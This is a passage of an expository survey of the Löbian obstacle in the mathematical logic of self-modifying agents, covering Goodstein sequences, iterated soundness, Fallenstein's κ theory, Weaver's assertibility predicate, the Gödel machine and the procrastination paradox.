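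Goodstein's proof uses the ordinals in the last column. Changing the base does not affect the ordinal, and subtracting 1 lowers it, so the ordinals fall at every step. They cannot fall forever, so the sequence ends. In the last row, ω·2 has become ω + 5. An agent takes the same kind of step when it goes from level ω·2 to level ω + 5.

For each starting number, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence ends, because the sequence is a finite calculation that PA can reproduce. Kirby and Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove that all these sequences end. Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, gives an elementary proof of their result that he thinks logicians could have found in the 1940s or 1950s.

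Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft of October 2013 uses the example to show what a successor loses, but marks as unchecked the claim that PA+1 proves the general statement. Results in the logic literature confirm the claim:

1. PA+1 contains the soundness schema for PA, so it proves that PA is Σ1-sound.
2. Σ1-soundness is equivalent to consistency with every true Π1 statement, also called 1-consistency. Łełyk and Walsh note that elementary arithmetic proves the equivalence, so PA+1 proves that PA is 1-consistent.
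3. According to *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024), PA proves that its own 1-consistency is equivalent to the statement that every primitive recursive Goodstein sequence ends. These are the sequences whose bases follow a certain kind of simple mechanical rule.
4. Raising the base by 1 each time is such a rule, so PA+1 proves that all the sequences described above end.

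The restriction to mechanical rules matters because PA cannot express statements about every possible choice of bases. Rathjen reports that Goodstein's original manuscript claimed that number theory could not prove his theorem. Paul Bernays, who refereed the paper in 1942, pointed out that the theorem could not even be stated in the system Goodstein had in mind, and Goodstein removed the claim.

Trusting only that PA is consistent is not enough for the version with mechanical rules. Łełyk and Walsh cite a result implying that adding true Π1 statements to PA never yields a proof that PA is 1-consistent. Con(PA) is such a statement, and so is the extra axiom of each theory in Fallenstein's endless sequence. None of those theories proves that all the sequences with mechanical rules end.

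The loss could affect an agent that wants the valve to be open some day. Its plan is to close the valve, ask a villager for a number, run the Goodstein sequence from that number, and reopen the valve when the sequence reaches 0. An agent that reasons in PA+1 can approve this plan without knowing the number, but one that reasons in PA can approve it only if it knows the number in advance, whatever that number is.

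### Handing down theorems

The parent can prevent this particular loss by giving the successor Goodstein's theorem as an axiom. Let G' be the statement that all the sequences end, and let the successor reason in PA plus G'. The parent, in PA+1, can argue as follows:

1. If PA plus G' proves φ, then PA proves G' → φ.
2. PA is sound, so G' → φ is true.
3. G' is a theorem of PA+1, so φ is true.

This works for any finite list of theorems the parent has proved, but the parent cannot hand over theorems it has not yet found.

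For Π1 goals such as "the tank never overflows", each parent only has to know that its successor's theory is consistent, so the same method lets an agent in PA+1 start a long line of successors. Let C1 be PA plus Con(PA), let C2 be PA plus Con(C1), and so on. PA+1 proves Con(PA), so by the argument above it proves that C1 is sound. It therefore proves Con(C1), then that C2 is sound, and so on for any finite number of steps. An agent in PA+1 can build a successor that uses C1000, which can build one that uses C999, and so on down to PA. The limit of seven rewrites in the ZFC example therefore applies to agents that require full soundness at every step.

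Pakhomov and Walsh quote a formula of the logician Ulf Schmerl that converts levels of full soundness into levels of Πn-soundness, for versions of these theories that can also mention an arbitrary set of numbers. For each class Πn, α levels of full soundness over PA prove the same Πn statements as εα levels of Πn-soundness over a much weaker arithmetic. Here ε0 is the first ordinal β for which ω^β = β, and ε1, ε2 and so on are the later ordinals with the same property. The conversion gives far more levels, but their number is still an ordinal, so a line of successors that descends through them still ends.

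### Can any other choice of theories go down forever?

The stack is only one way of choosing a weaker theory at each step. Logicians have studied what happens with any choice of theories whose axioms a program can list:

| What each theory proves about the next | Condition on the theories | Can a program generate an endless sequence? |
|---|---|---|
| It is consistent | All are sound and contain PA | Yes |
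| It is consistent, and PA proves in one statement that this holds throughout | All are consistent and contain PA | No |
| It is Σ1-sound | All are Σ1-sound and contain elementary arithmetic | Yes |
| It is Σ2-sound | The first is Σ2-sound and all contain elementary arithmetic | No |
| Every instance of its soundness schema | All are consistent and contain PA | Yes |

Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay proved the results in the first two rows, which Łełyk and Walsh state as a single theorem. The proof of the negative half resembles the earlier proof for Σ2-soundness, except that the first theory contains PA and so can itself prove the general statement about the rest of the sequence.

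In Pakhomov and Walsh's endless sequence for Σ1-soundness, each theory includes the false claim that a certain proof exists in a fragment of PA. Let p be the code of that proof. Theory n adds that one can repeat the step to Π2-soundness p − n times over elementary arithmetic. Each move to the next theory uses up one repetition. For any particular number, elementary arithmetic can check that p must be larger, so the theories never prove that the repetitions have run out.

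In the last row of the table, each theory proves that the next one is sound, which is the kind of proof a parent needs. Albert Visser published this sequence in 1988, and Łełyk and Walsh give a new proof of his result using the same trick as Fallenstein's sequence, with the soundness schema in place of consistency. But none of Visser's theories is even Σ1-sound, so what each one proves about the next is false. With a "some day" goal, a parent could approve a successor that fails in the same way as the one that reasoned in W, because the parent's proof that its successor is sound is only as reliable as the parent's own theory.

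All the endless sequences in the table also depend on self-reference or other special devices. Łełyk and Walsh doubt that anyone can easily build such a sequence, if at all, from natural theories, meaning those that mathematicians use for other reasons.

For a stronger kind of soundness, endless descent is impossible whether or not a program can generate the sequence. A Π¹₁ statement begins with "for every set of numbers", and the rest of it quantifies only over numbers. Pakhomov and Walsh show that there is no infinite sequence of Π¹₁-sound theories in which each proves the next one Π¹₁-sound, provided the theories all contain ACA0, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers that proves the same arithmetical statements as PA.

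Each of these theories therefore has a rank, the smallest ordinal above the ranks of all the Π¹₁-sound theories that it proves Π¹₁-sound. The rank measures how far a line of descent can go if the agents may choose any theories. In a stack built on ACA0 with Π¹₁-soundness in place of full soundness, the theory at level α has rank exactly α. So an agent at that level cannot get a longer line of descent by choosing its successors' theories from outside the stack.

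## Attempts to keep trust from running down

In the stack of theories T+n, every parent gives its successor a weaker theory, so every line of successors ends. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper describes three attempts to avoid this that fail and two that work but have drawbacks. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, December 2013) proposes another that works but has drawbacks.

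### Accepting whatever is provably acceptable

Call an action good if it leads to ∅ or G. A1 cannot get from "T proves that A0's action is good" to "A0's action is good", so a designer might try to build this step into the criterion of action. Suppose an action b counts as acceptable if it is good, or if T proves that it is acceptable. The definition is circular, but the construction that produced L in Löb's proof turns it into an ordinary sentence ψ(b), for which T proves:

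ψ(b) ↔ (b → (∅ ∨ G)) ∨ □ψ(b).

Each agent now acts only after proving that its action is acceptable. A1 can see from A0's program that if A0 takes an action b, then T proves ψ(b), and so b is acceptable by the second half of the definition. A1 can therefore prove, without using the soundness schema, that A0 takes only acceptable actions.

One would expect a proof that an action is acceptable to rest, sooner or later, on a proof that it is good. Löb's theorem shows that it need not. Let b be the action of writing 3 and 5 into the two registers:

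1. T proves □ψ(b) → ψ(b), because being provably acceptable is one of the two ways to be acceptable.
2. By Löb's theorem, T proves ψ(b).

These two lines work for every action, so the agent may write any numbers and build any machine. Writing 3 and 5 is acceptable in the defined sense because T proves that it is, so T has not proved anything false. But "acceptable" no longer has any connection with what the registers hold. The sentence ψ(b) behaves like the one Henkin asked about in 1952, which is equivalent to its own provability.

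Separate rules for outside actions and internal changes would restore the connection. An outside action would have to provably lead to the goal, and a change to the agent's own software would have to leave it provably following both rules. Writing 3 and 5 is an outside action, so it would fail the first rule. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff object that the boundary gives little protection, because an agent forbidden to make an internal change could build an outside device that makes the change for it.

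### An endless list of theories

The stack T+n has a bottom. A designer could try a list without one, in which each theory trusts the next:

Un = PA + the soundness schema for Un+1.

An agent that uses U0 could license a successor that uses U1, which could license one that uses U2, and so on. No theory in this sequence has its own soundness schema as an axiom. All of them contain PA, so no successor would use a theory weaker than PA.

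The definition is circular in its own way, since U0 depends on U1, U1 depends on U2, and there is no last theory to start from. Stiennon (2013), in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, wrote up a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition. The list therefore exists, but its theories are inconsistent. The 2013 paper's argument is roughly this:

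1. U1 looks just like U0 with every index raised by one. Raising the indices in a U0 proof of 0 = 1 would give a U1 proof of 0 = 1.
2. U0 can prove this, and its axioms imply that U1 is consistent.
3. So U0 proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

The shift in step 1 needs care, because a proof may use a fact about one index that is false of the next, for instance that 1 is odd. Löb's theorem gives the same result without any shifting. Let I be the sentence "every theory on the list is inconsistent", and reason in PA:

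1. Suppose PA proves I. Every Un contains PA, so Un proves that Un+1 is inconsistent.
2. The axioms of Un also imply that Un+1 is consistent, so Un is inconsistent.
3. This holds for every n, so I is true.

PA has now proved "if PA proves I, then I", so by Löb's theorem it proves I. Since everything PA proves is true, every theory on the list is inconsistent, and an agent that uses U0 could prove any action good.

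### Proofs that a proof exists

An engineer who believes that T is sound will accept an action if T proves that it is good, provably good, or provably provably good. A designer could let the agent do the same by acting on a proof of φ, □φ, □□φ, and so on, where φ is the claim that the action is good. If A0 acts on a proof at one depth, A1 would only have to accept proofs at the next depth.

Weaver points out that the agent might prove "φ or □φ" without being able to prove either half. He calls this problem disjunctive trust and credits it in this form to Cameron Freer. For example, suppose a plan for the water tank has a machine search through all T proofs for a contradiction and flood the tank if it finds one. The plan is good if and only if T is consistent. T proves that the plan is good or provably good, because an inconsistent T would prove everything, including that the plan is good.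 But if T is sound, it does not prove that the plan is good, by Gödel's second theorem. The claims that the plan is provably good, provably provably good, and so on are then false, so T does not prove them either. The agent therefore has no proof on which it may act, even though the engineer can see that the plan is safe.

The designer could replace the separate sentences with a single criterion, "there is some depth at which the action is provably good", where depth 0 means that the action is simply good. T proves this for the search plan, since either depth 0 or depth 1 will do. However, when A1 reasons about a successor A0 that uses this criterion, it learns from A0's program that T proves some depth exists, and it needs to conclude that some depth does exist. Going one level deeper doesn't help, because T may prove that there is such a number without proving it of any particular number.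 For example, the theory W, which is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", proves that the search for a contradiction in PA will end, but doesn't prove of any particular step that the search ends there.

Löb's theorem extends this failure to any criterion C(b) that T can express. If A1 and A0 both reason in T and use C, then A1 needs □C(b) → C(b), which T proves only for actions where it already proves C(b). Under the circular definition of "acceptable", T proves the criterion for every action, so the agent approves everything. If T is sound, it does not prove the stacked-proof criterion for writing 3 and 5, so A1 lacks the step it needs.

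A cruder remedy, which Weaver shows cannot work, is to delete every "it is provable that" from a sentence before deciding whether the sentence permits an action. PA proves "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves 0 = 1". Deleting the references to provability leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

### A condition that holds case by case

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the endless list by attaching a condition to each theory's trust in the next:

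Rn = PA + "if n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, then □φ → φ", for every φ,

where □ stands for provability in Rn+1. Fallenstein later used the same device for the sequence in which each theory proves only that the next is consistent. As there, each theory can check the condition for its own number, so if ZF is consistent, Rn proves the full soundness schema for Rn+1. An agent that uses R0 can therefore start an endless line of successors, and none of them falls below PA.

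The condition blocks the collapse because PA cannot prove that it holds for every n at once. R0 is consistent if ZF is. Suppose R0 proved 0 = 1. The first false line of that proof would be one of the new axioms, and such an axiom is false only if the condition holds for 0 and R1 also proves something false. The same reasoning applies to R1, then to R2, and so on, so the condition holds for every number and ZF is consistent. ZF can carry out this argument, so, as with Fallenstein's sequence, if R0 were inconsistent, ZF would prove its own consistency.

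The drawback is that R0 proves that ZF is inconsistent. If the condition held for every number, each theory would trust the next without restriction, as on the failed list, and a version of the same Löbian argument would produce a contradiction. This reasoning can be formalized in R0, so R0 proves that the condition fails somewhere, meaning that some number codes a contradiction in ZF. The designer can't reduce the problem by replacing ZF with PA. R0 trusts R1, which contains PA, so R0 proves that PA is consistent. If R0 also proved that PA is inconsistent, R0 would itself be inconsistent and therefore useless.

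As Fallenstein puts it, the theories are consistent but unsound. They are good enough for a goal like "the tank never overflows", but an agent whose goal is for something to happen "some day" could wait forever for a contradiction in ZF, much as the successor that reasoned in W waited for one in PA. No cleverer condition would make such a list sound, since that would contradict the Σ2-soundness result from which Łełyk and Walsh start.

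### An unspecified number of steps

Fallenstein's κ theory, Tκ, lets every agent in the line use the same theory. It is PA with an extra symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that the axioms never specify. For every formula φ it has the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)),

where □ stands for provability in Tκ itself. So if κ is above 0 and Tκ proves something about κ, the agent may believe it about κ − 1.

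Suppose each agent may act only after proving that the tank will not overflow during the κ minutes that follow. Building A0 takes A1 one minute, during which the inlet valve stays shut, and the valve also stays shut until A0 acts. A1 can then reason as follows:

1. If A0 takes an action, then Tκ proves that the tank is safe for κ minutes after it. (A1 learns this from A0's program.)
2. If κ > 0, the tank is therefore safe for κ − 1 minutes after A0's action.
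3. With the minute that A1 spends on building, this makes at least κ minutes.
4. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove.

A1 has met its own criterion and may build A0, and A0 can use the same argument for its own successor.

An engineer can confirm that everything Tκ proves is true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially, because their condition fails. Suppose all the theorems are true when κ is 3. If Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(3) is true, which is what the axiom requires when κ is 4. The axioms are therefore true for 4 as well, and the same reasoning extends to any number. Since the proof A1 found is valid for every κ, the tank is safe for any number of minutes.

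Unlike R0, Tκ proves nothing false about ordinary numbers. But the agent cannot make the engineer's last inference. Tκ does not even prove that κ is above 0, since it would then prove its own consistency. The method also needs a goal that can be divided into steps, so it suits "the tank never overflows" better than "some day the valve is open". It is also hard to say what a machine's belief about κ would mean as a belief about the world. Even with a shared theory, mathematical strength may still decrease, since a note from MIRI's December 2013 workshop, also by Fallenstein, concerns such a decrease in one formalization of the κ method.

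### "Assertible" instead of "true"

Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, gave a tutorial on his response to the 2013 paper at that workshop. He starts from an arithmetical theory such as PA and adds a predicate for sentences that are assertible, meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for them. Write As(φ) for "φ is assertible". The axioms include:

- φ → As(φ).
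- As(φ → ψ) → (As(φ) → As(ψ)).
- If φ(n) is assertible for every n, then "for every n, φ(n)" is assertible.
- Each of the system's other axioms is assertible.

He leaves out As(φ) → φ, which would endorse every justification, including those that rely on the principle itself. He also uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume "φ or not φ" for sentences about assertibility. The system refutes the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" without contradiction, but adding either of the missing principles would let it prove that an absurdity is assertible, or worse.

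With these axioms the system proves, in a single sentence, that everything it proves is assertible. This follows by induction on the lines of a proof, since the axioms are assertible and the rule of inference leads from assertible sentences to assertible ones. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because the conclusion is As(φ) and the system cannot in general derive φ from As(φ).

Weaver then adds the rule that if φ permits an agent to take an action, so does As(φ). This lets the agent carry out the plan to search for a contradiction in T, provided T is a system of this kind. The agent has proved that the plan is good or provably good. If the plan is good, the statement that it is good is assertible by the first axiom. If it is provably good, the same statement is assertible because everything provable is.

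The rule is safe if the original theory is sound. The system then proves no false sentence of arithmetic. It also never proves that such a sentence is assertible, or that it is assertible that the sentence is assertible, and so on for any number of repetitions. Consistency is not enough, because starting from the consistent theory W, the system proves that 0 = 1 is provable and therefore assertible.

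Building a second agent that acts by itself is harder, because the first agent must approve all its future judgements at once. Weaver adds symbols κ1, κ2, κ3 and so on, with the axioms κ1 = κ2 + 1, κ2 = κ3 + 1 and so on. The first agent may act if it proves that its action makes the goal assertible κ1 times over, the second needs κ2 times, and all of them reason in one system. The first can then argue:

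1. The second agent acts only if the system proves that its action makes the goal assertible κ2 times over.
2. Whatever the system proves is assertible.
3. So the goal is assertible κ2 + 1 times over, which is κ1 times.

This is the first agent's own criterion, as long as that agent can also prove that the second agent will act, or counts a search that finds nothing as a success.

No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these equations, because κ1 would have to be larger than every whole number. Any finite collection of the equations can hold, so they create no contradiction, and Weaver suggests thinking of κ1 as an unspecified, very large number. He assumes without proof that his soundness results carry over to the enlarged system. This leaves a gap, because his safety result covers only ordinary numbers of repetitions. He calls his solution nonstandard, as he does the two in the 2013 paper,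 and doubts that the problem as stated has a standard solution.

### What a full solution would have to provide

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that can approve an endless sequence of successors whose mathematical strength stays above a fixed level. They think both of their constructions technically achieve this. They also wanted a theory that a rational agent could sensibly believe, but they do not claim to have found one. R0 is wrong about ZF, and nobody has explained what κ should mean to the agent that uses it.

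Another goal was to let an agent act on a theorem when it knows only that the theorem has a proof. Weaver's rule allows this for single actions, but the agent can conclude only that the theorem is "assertible", not that it is "true".

They also asked for a theory that generalizes from its own proofs. If it proves "for every n, φ(n) is provable", it should also prove "for every n, φ(n)". Weaver shows that no consistent theory T of the usual kind can do this in general. Let φ(n) be "n does not code a T proof of 0 = 1", and reason in T:

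1. Take any number n. If it does not code such a proof, a calculation shows this, so φ(n) is provable.
2. If it does code such a proof, T is inconsistent and proves everything, so φ(n) is again provable.
3. So for every n, φ(n) is provable.

If T could drop "is provable", it would have proved its own consistency. In Weaver's system, the same reasoning shows only that the system's consistency is assertible, and his rule lets an agent act on that.

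## An agent that must rely on its own later reasoning

In the examples so far, a parent decides whether to build another machine. An agent that builds nothing and leaves its own code unchanged faces much the same problem, because it will later run the same program and act on proofs it has not yet found. If its present choice turns out well only if it acts well later, it has to prove something about those later proofs.

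Many models of AI avoid this problem by assumption. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, assumes that its future versions will choose the actions with the highest expected utility. Fallenstein and Soares start instead from a framework by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is part of its environment. Such an agent has to treat its future behaviour as a fact about the world, and it needs the same kind of argument to justify keeping its program as to justify a complete redesign.

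### A choice that includes the next program

In the 2014 model, the agent makes one observation o and takes one action a, each from a finite set. The action determines both what the machine does outwardly, such as moving a valve, and its internal state afterwards. "Open the valve and keep the present program" is one action, and "open the valve and install program B" is another. Keeping the program therefore needs a justification, like any other action.

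The expected utility of taking action a after observation o is EU(o, a), a number between 0 and 1. The agent needs only a definition of this function in the language of set theory and never has to calculate a value. Like the agents in Soares's report, the agent has three parts:

- A fallback policy gives a default action πfb(o) for each observation.
- A suggester looks for something better. It returns either an error or an action a with a proof, in a theory T, that EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, πfb(o)).
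- A checker goes through the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes a. Otherwise it takes the default action.

Fallenstein and Soares relate the design to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's hope for an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". A fallback such as "do nothing" guards against destruction, and the designer picks a suggester that seems likely to make the AI beneficial.

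### The argument for carrying on

Suppose the agent considers an action a that will leave it with policy π′ at the next observation. This policy has the same design, with its own fallback π′fb and a checker for proofs in a theory T′. If the agent doesn't change its code, π′ is its present policy. To justify a, the agent needs T to prove three things.

The first is what the action leads to:

EU(o, a) = P′(∗) · EU′(∗) + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′)).

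The sum runs over the possible next observations o′, P′ gives their probabilities, and EU′ is the expected utility from then on. The symbol ∗ stands for the case in which the program loses control of what the machine does next, for example because lightning strikes the computer.

T must also prove that the new fallback is good enough. If the agent took a and then used only the new fallback, it would do at least as well as by using the old fallback now:

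P′(∗) · EU′(∗) + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′fb(o′)) ≥ EU(o, πfb(o)).

Finally, T must prove the soundness schema for T′, for every formula φ:

for every n, □_T′ φ(n) → φ(n).

The agent can then argue as follows:

1. For every o′, either T′ proves that π′(o′) is at least as good as the new fallback action, or π′(o′) is that fallback action. (The agent proves this by reading the program.)
2. If T′ proves that π′(o′) is at least as good, then it is at least as good. (This is the soundness schema.)
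3. So for every o′, EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, π′fb(o′)).
4. The value of a is therefore at least what it would be with the new fallback, and this is at least EU(o, πfb(o)).

Line 4 is the statement that the checker requires.

Take a tank controller whose fallback is to shut the valve and switch itself off, which is worth 0.7 now. It considers leaving the valve open and running for one more minute with its program unchanged. There is a 10 percent chance of a power failure, with a value of 0.5. There is a 30 percent chance that it will see a high water level, where the fallback would be worth 0.9, and a 60 percent chance of a low level, where the fallback would be worth 0.7. If it used only the fallback in the next minute, running on would be worth

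0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.74.

This is more than 0.7, so continuing to run is justified if the controller's choices in the next minute will be no worse than the fallback.

Now let T and T′ both be ZFC. Line 1 and the facts about the tank cause no difficulty, but line 2 fails because ZFC does not prove its own soundness schema. By this argument, the controller cannot justify running for another minute, even though nothing about it would change. It could try to compare the finitely many relevant actions directly, but then it would be doing the next minute's reasoning now.

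Ahrenbach shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent even for a single agent with no later self, if the agent can form self-referential sentences like the L in Löb's proof. In a logic of knowledge, □φ means "the agent knows φ". The three derivability conditions hold, and so does □φ → φ, because nobody can know something false. By Löb's theorem, every sentence then follows. Beliefs can be false, so logics of belief drop □φ → φ. But the usual one, KD45, keeps the rule that the agent does not believe a contradiction, □⊥ → ⊥, and ⊥ follows from this rule by Löb's theorem.

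### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite useful, fits this model closely. Fallenstein and Soares describe it as an agent with a suggester, a checker, and a fallback, which is to remain a Gödel machine. To rewrite itself as a different Gödel machine that checks proofs in the same theory, it needs the soundness schema for that theory, which it cannot prove. It could restrict itself to successors with weaker theories, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable.

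The fallback also creates a difficulty, because the machine must prove that a rewrite has strictly higher utility than carrying on, and carrying on means accepting more proofs in the same theory. If the theory were inconsistent, the suggester might use the contradiction to "prove" that some program is useful, and the checker would accept the proof. That program could be terrible, but it could also be the best possible one. The machine cannot prove that its theory is consistent, so it cannot rule out that carrying on would lead to the best possible program. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it cannot prove any action strictly better than its fallback.

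That conclusion seems too broad. In Schmidhuber's lever example, the machine could be earning the maximum reward at every step, but it is running a set-up phase that earns nothing. If it continues, it loses at least one step's reward, which even a perfect program installed afterwards could not recover. The machine can prove this without reasoning about its later proofs. The difficulty arises for rewrites whose advantage depends on what the machine will prove later.

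A faster proof checker is a rewrite of this kind. Suppose the machine spends half its time looking for rewrites and finds a checker that is twice as fast. It could then check more candidates in the same time, but this helps only if the additional rewrites it accepts are improvements. The machine may be able to prove that one particular rewrite is an improvement, but it would need a proof that covers any rewrite it might accept among the candidates the faster checker might reach. More modestly, the machine could examine only the candidates it would have examined anyway and give the time saved to its problem solver, provided it can prove that the solver never does worse with more time.

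A commenter on *AI reflection problem* defended the machine by saying that it compares its whole source code with a whole replacement and never evaluates the verifier alone. That is correct, but the value of keeping the old code still depends on which rewrites its verifier will accept.

### The agent that never presses the button

So far, an agent that could trust its later self would seem to be better off. Fallenstein and Soares give an example in which it does much worse. An agent wants a certain button to get pressed and does not care when. It can press the button now, which is action 1, or do nothing, which is action 0. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same code. There is only one observation, ô, and the values are:

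- EU(ô, 1) = 1.
- EU(ô, 0) = EU(ô, the agent's own next action).
- πfb(ô) = 1, so the fallback is to press.

Before it may wait, the agent needs a proof that EU(ô, 0) ≥ 1. Let its theory T contain the soundness schema for T itself as an axiom. The suggester can then offer this proof:

1. At the next step, the agent either presses the button or has a proof in T that waiting is worth at least 1.
2. If it presses, the result is worth 1.
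3. If it has the proof, waiting is worth at least 1, because whatever T proves is true.
4. So waiting now is worth at least 1.

The proof is valid, so the agent waits. At the next step it finds the same proof and waits again, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, after people who always plan to do their work later.

The equation for waiting allows the mistake. If the agent always waits, the equation only sets the value of waiting equal to itself, so any number satisfies it. The real value is 0 because the button is never pressed, but the agent's trust in its own proofs lets it conclude that the value is 1.

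A theory with its own soundness schema as an axiom is inconsistent, so an agent using it was bound to approve some bad actions. But this proof resembles ordinary planning and does not need a contrived self-referential sentence, so Fallenstein and Soares expect the problem to affect other kinds of agents that trust their successors' reasoning enough. They report almost the same failure in Christiano's probabilistic logic, which was meant to avoid the Löbian obstacle.

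If T is plain ZFC, line 3 fails. The agent has no proof that waiting is good enough, so it falls back on pressing the button and immediately gets a utility of 1. The obstacle helps the agent in this example, and Fallenstein and Soares describe it as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox".

Waiting for one step would have been harmless, since the agent would have pressed the button at the next. But this is true only because the agent cannot prove it. Suppose the suggester finds a proof of "waiting is worth 1" whenever one exists. If ZFC proved the sentence, the agent would wait forever and the sentence would be false. If ZFC does not prove it, the agent presses the button and the sentence is true. The sentence is therefore true exactly if it is unprovable, like the one Gödel used in 1931.

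There are good reasons to doubt that a real machine would delay forever. One is that endless delay needs endless time. If the agent knows that the button will stop working after step 100, it cannot justify waiting at step 100, so it presses the button by then, which achieves its goal. A small risk has a similar effect. If at each step there is a 1 percent chance that the machine breaks down with the button unpressed, waiting is worth at most 0.99, and a consistent theory that proves this bound cannot also prove that waiting is worth 1. However, ZFC can describe a world without a last moment, and an agent that reasons in ZFC should get the right answer there too.

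Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring back the procrastination paradox. This is hard to do with a sequence of theories. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presents a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about infinite sequences of theories in which each theory contains PA and proves the next one sound. These theories have only nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each theory therefore proves something false of the ordinary numbers.

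The button shows how this can happen when a program generates the theories. Let agent n reason in Tn, and let it wait exactly if Tn proves that some later agent will press the button:

1. Tn proves that agent n+1 either presses the button or has a proof in Tn+1 that a later agent will.
2. Tn also proves that Tn+1 is sound, so it proves that some agent after agent n will press the button.
3. This is true for every n, so every agent waits.
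4. No agent ever presses the button, although every theory proves that one will.

The repaired list R0, R1, R2 and so on is a sequence of this kind, so its agents would not press the button. The sound sequence that Christiano and Fallenstein worked out avoids this problem because each theory proves the next one sound only for Π1 statements, and "the button gets pressed some day" is not a Π1 statement. *Vingean Reflection*, a post written after a MIRI summer workshop on these questions, reports that the existing solutions solved both the obstacle and the paradox but were still unsatisfactory. It was harder to see what was wrong with them because there were no examples left on which they failed.

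### Agents that may quit, continue or explode

The agent with the button lost nothing by distrusting its later self. In a slightly different game, the same distrust is costly. Imagine an endless line of agents A0, A1, A2 and so on, each of which may quit, continue or explode. The payoffs for agent n are:

- Quitting earns 0.
- Exploding earns −10.
- Continuing earns 2⁻ⁿ plus whatever agent n+1 earns.

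If all the agents continue, A0 gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. If A0 continues and A1 explodes, A0 gets 1 − 10 = −9.

All the agents reason in PA. Each has a list of claims of the form "this action earns at least u", starting with the highest u, and takes the first action for which PA proves the claim. Suppose that both A0 and A1 have "quitting earns at least 0" on their lists, and that A1's list happens to begin with "exploding earns at least 1". Then A0 quits:

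1. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that exploding earns at least 1, and A1 would explode.
2. To prove that A1 will not explode, PA would have to prove that it does not prove this claim, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, it cannot.
3. So PA does not prove that continuing earns A0 more than −9.
4. PA does prove that quitting earns 0, so A0 quits.

A1 would not have exploded, because PA does not prove the false claim at the top of its list. A1 would instead move on and either quit or continue with a payoff of at least 0. A0 therefore gives up at least 1 by quitting.

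The agents can all continue if they consider claims in a different order. Suppose PA proves that every agent's list begins with a claim that continuing earns at least u, where u is slightly less than the agent's payoff if everyone continues forever (so just below 2 for A0 and just below 1 for A1). If PA proves that all the agents continue, it also proves each agent's first claim, so all the agents do continue. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves that all the agents continue. But the argument fails if any agent has to consider exploding before it reaches a suitable claim about continuing.

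### From "each" to "all"

Suppose a tank controller has proved that, for every minute n, it can prove that the tank does not overflow in minute n. It then tries to conclude that the tank never overflows.

Many general statements are hard to prove even though each instance is easy. Weaver's example is the statement that, for every n, the first n digits of π do not contain 100 nines in a row. If this is true for a particular n, a computer can verify it, but there may be no general reason why it is true for every n. Nobody would call an agent irrational for failing to prove the general statement. The controller's position is more awkward because it has already proved that every instance is provable.

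Weaver showed that no consistent theory T of the usual kind can always go from proving "for every n, φ(n) is provable" to proving "φ(n) for every n". When φ(n) can be checked mechanically, as with whether the tank overflows in minute n of a computable world, the missing assumption is that T is consistent. In such cases, T proves "for every n, φ(n) is provable" if and only if it proves "if T is consistent, then φ(n) for every n".

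If every φ(n) is provable but some number fails the check, T proves both that this number passes and that it fails, so T is inconsistent. This proves the conditional. The argument for the other direction is similar to Weaver's argument for the sentence "n does not code a T proof of 0 = 1".

The controller has therefore proved that if its theory T is consistent, the tank never overflows. To drop the condition, it needs Con(T), just as A1 needs it to build a successor that uses T and has a Π1 goal.

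Weaver had come across the same step in an earlier debate. His *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*, first circulated in 2005, discussed a "rational actor" with a fixed view of the foundations of mathematics, using the example of a predicativist, who accepts only sets that one can build up from below. According to the logicians Georg Kreisel and Solomon Feferman, a predicativist can recognise every ordinal below Γ0, but not Γ0 itself. Weaver objected that if we can see that the actor would accept every statement in some collection, the actor should be able to see this too, and could then also assert that the collection is consistent.

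One reply Weaver considered was that the actor can see that each statement has an acceptable proof but cannot go on to accept them all. He found it "difficult to imagine a plausible set of beliefs" that would prevent this step, yet his own 2013 proof shows that every consistent theory of the usual kind prevents it in some cases. Both can be true if the rational actor may change theories. An actor who starts in T and comes to believe that T is sound can take the step for proofs in T, but is then reasoning in T+1. A proof-based agent whose criterion requires proofs in T cannot switch theories in this way.

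Weaver similarly asked why Kreisel's predicativist, who may infer in each particular case that what a certain theory proves is true, may not accept the general statement that such inferences are correct. For a proof-based agent, the reason is Löb's theorem. If T is sound, the agent would never err in inferring φ from a proof of □φ, but T cannot prove □φ → φ in general.

### A theorem that nobody has proved

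An agent also relies on its own reasoning when it uses results from memory. Suppose the controller proved φ on Friday and recorded the result but not the proof. On Saturday, even if it can establish that its notes are accurate, it can conclude only that φ is provable. Weaver describes a machine that can prove a proof of φ exists and has a program for writing it out, but the proof is astronomically long. The machine "cannot even trust itself", since it may not act on φ until it has the proof.

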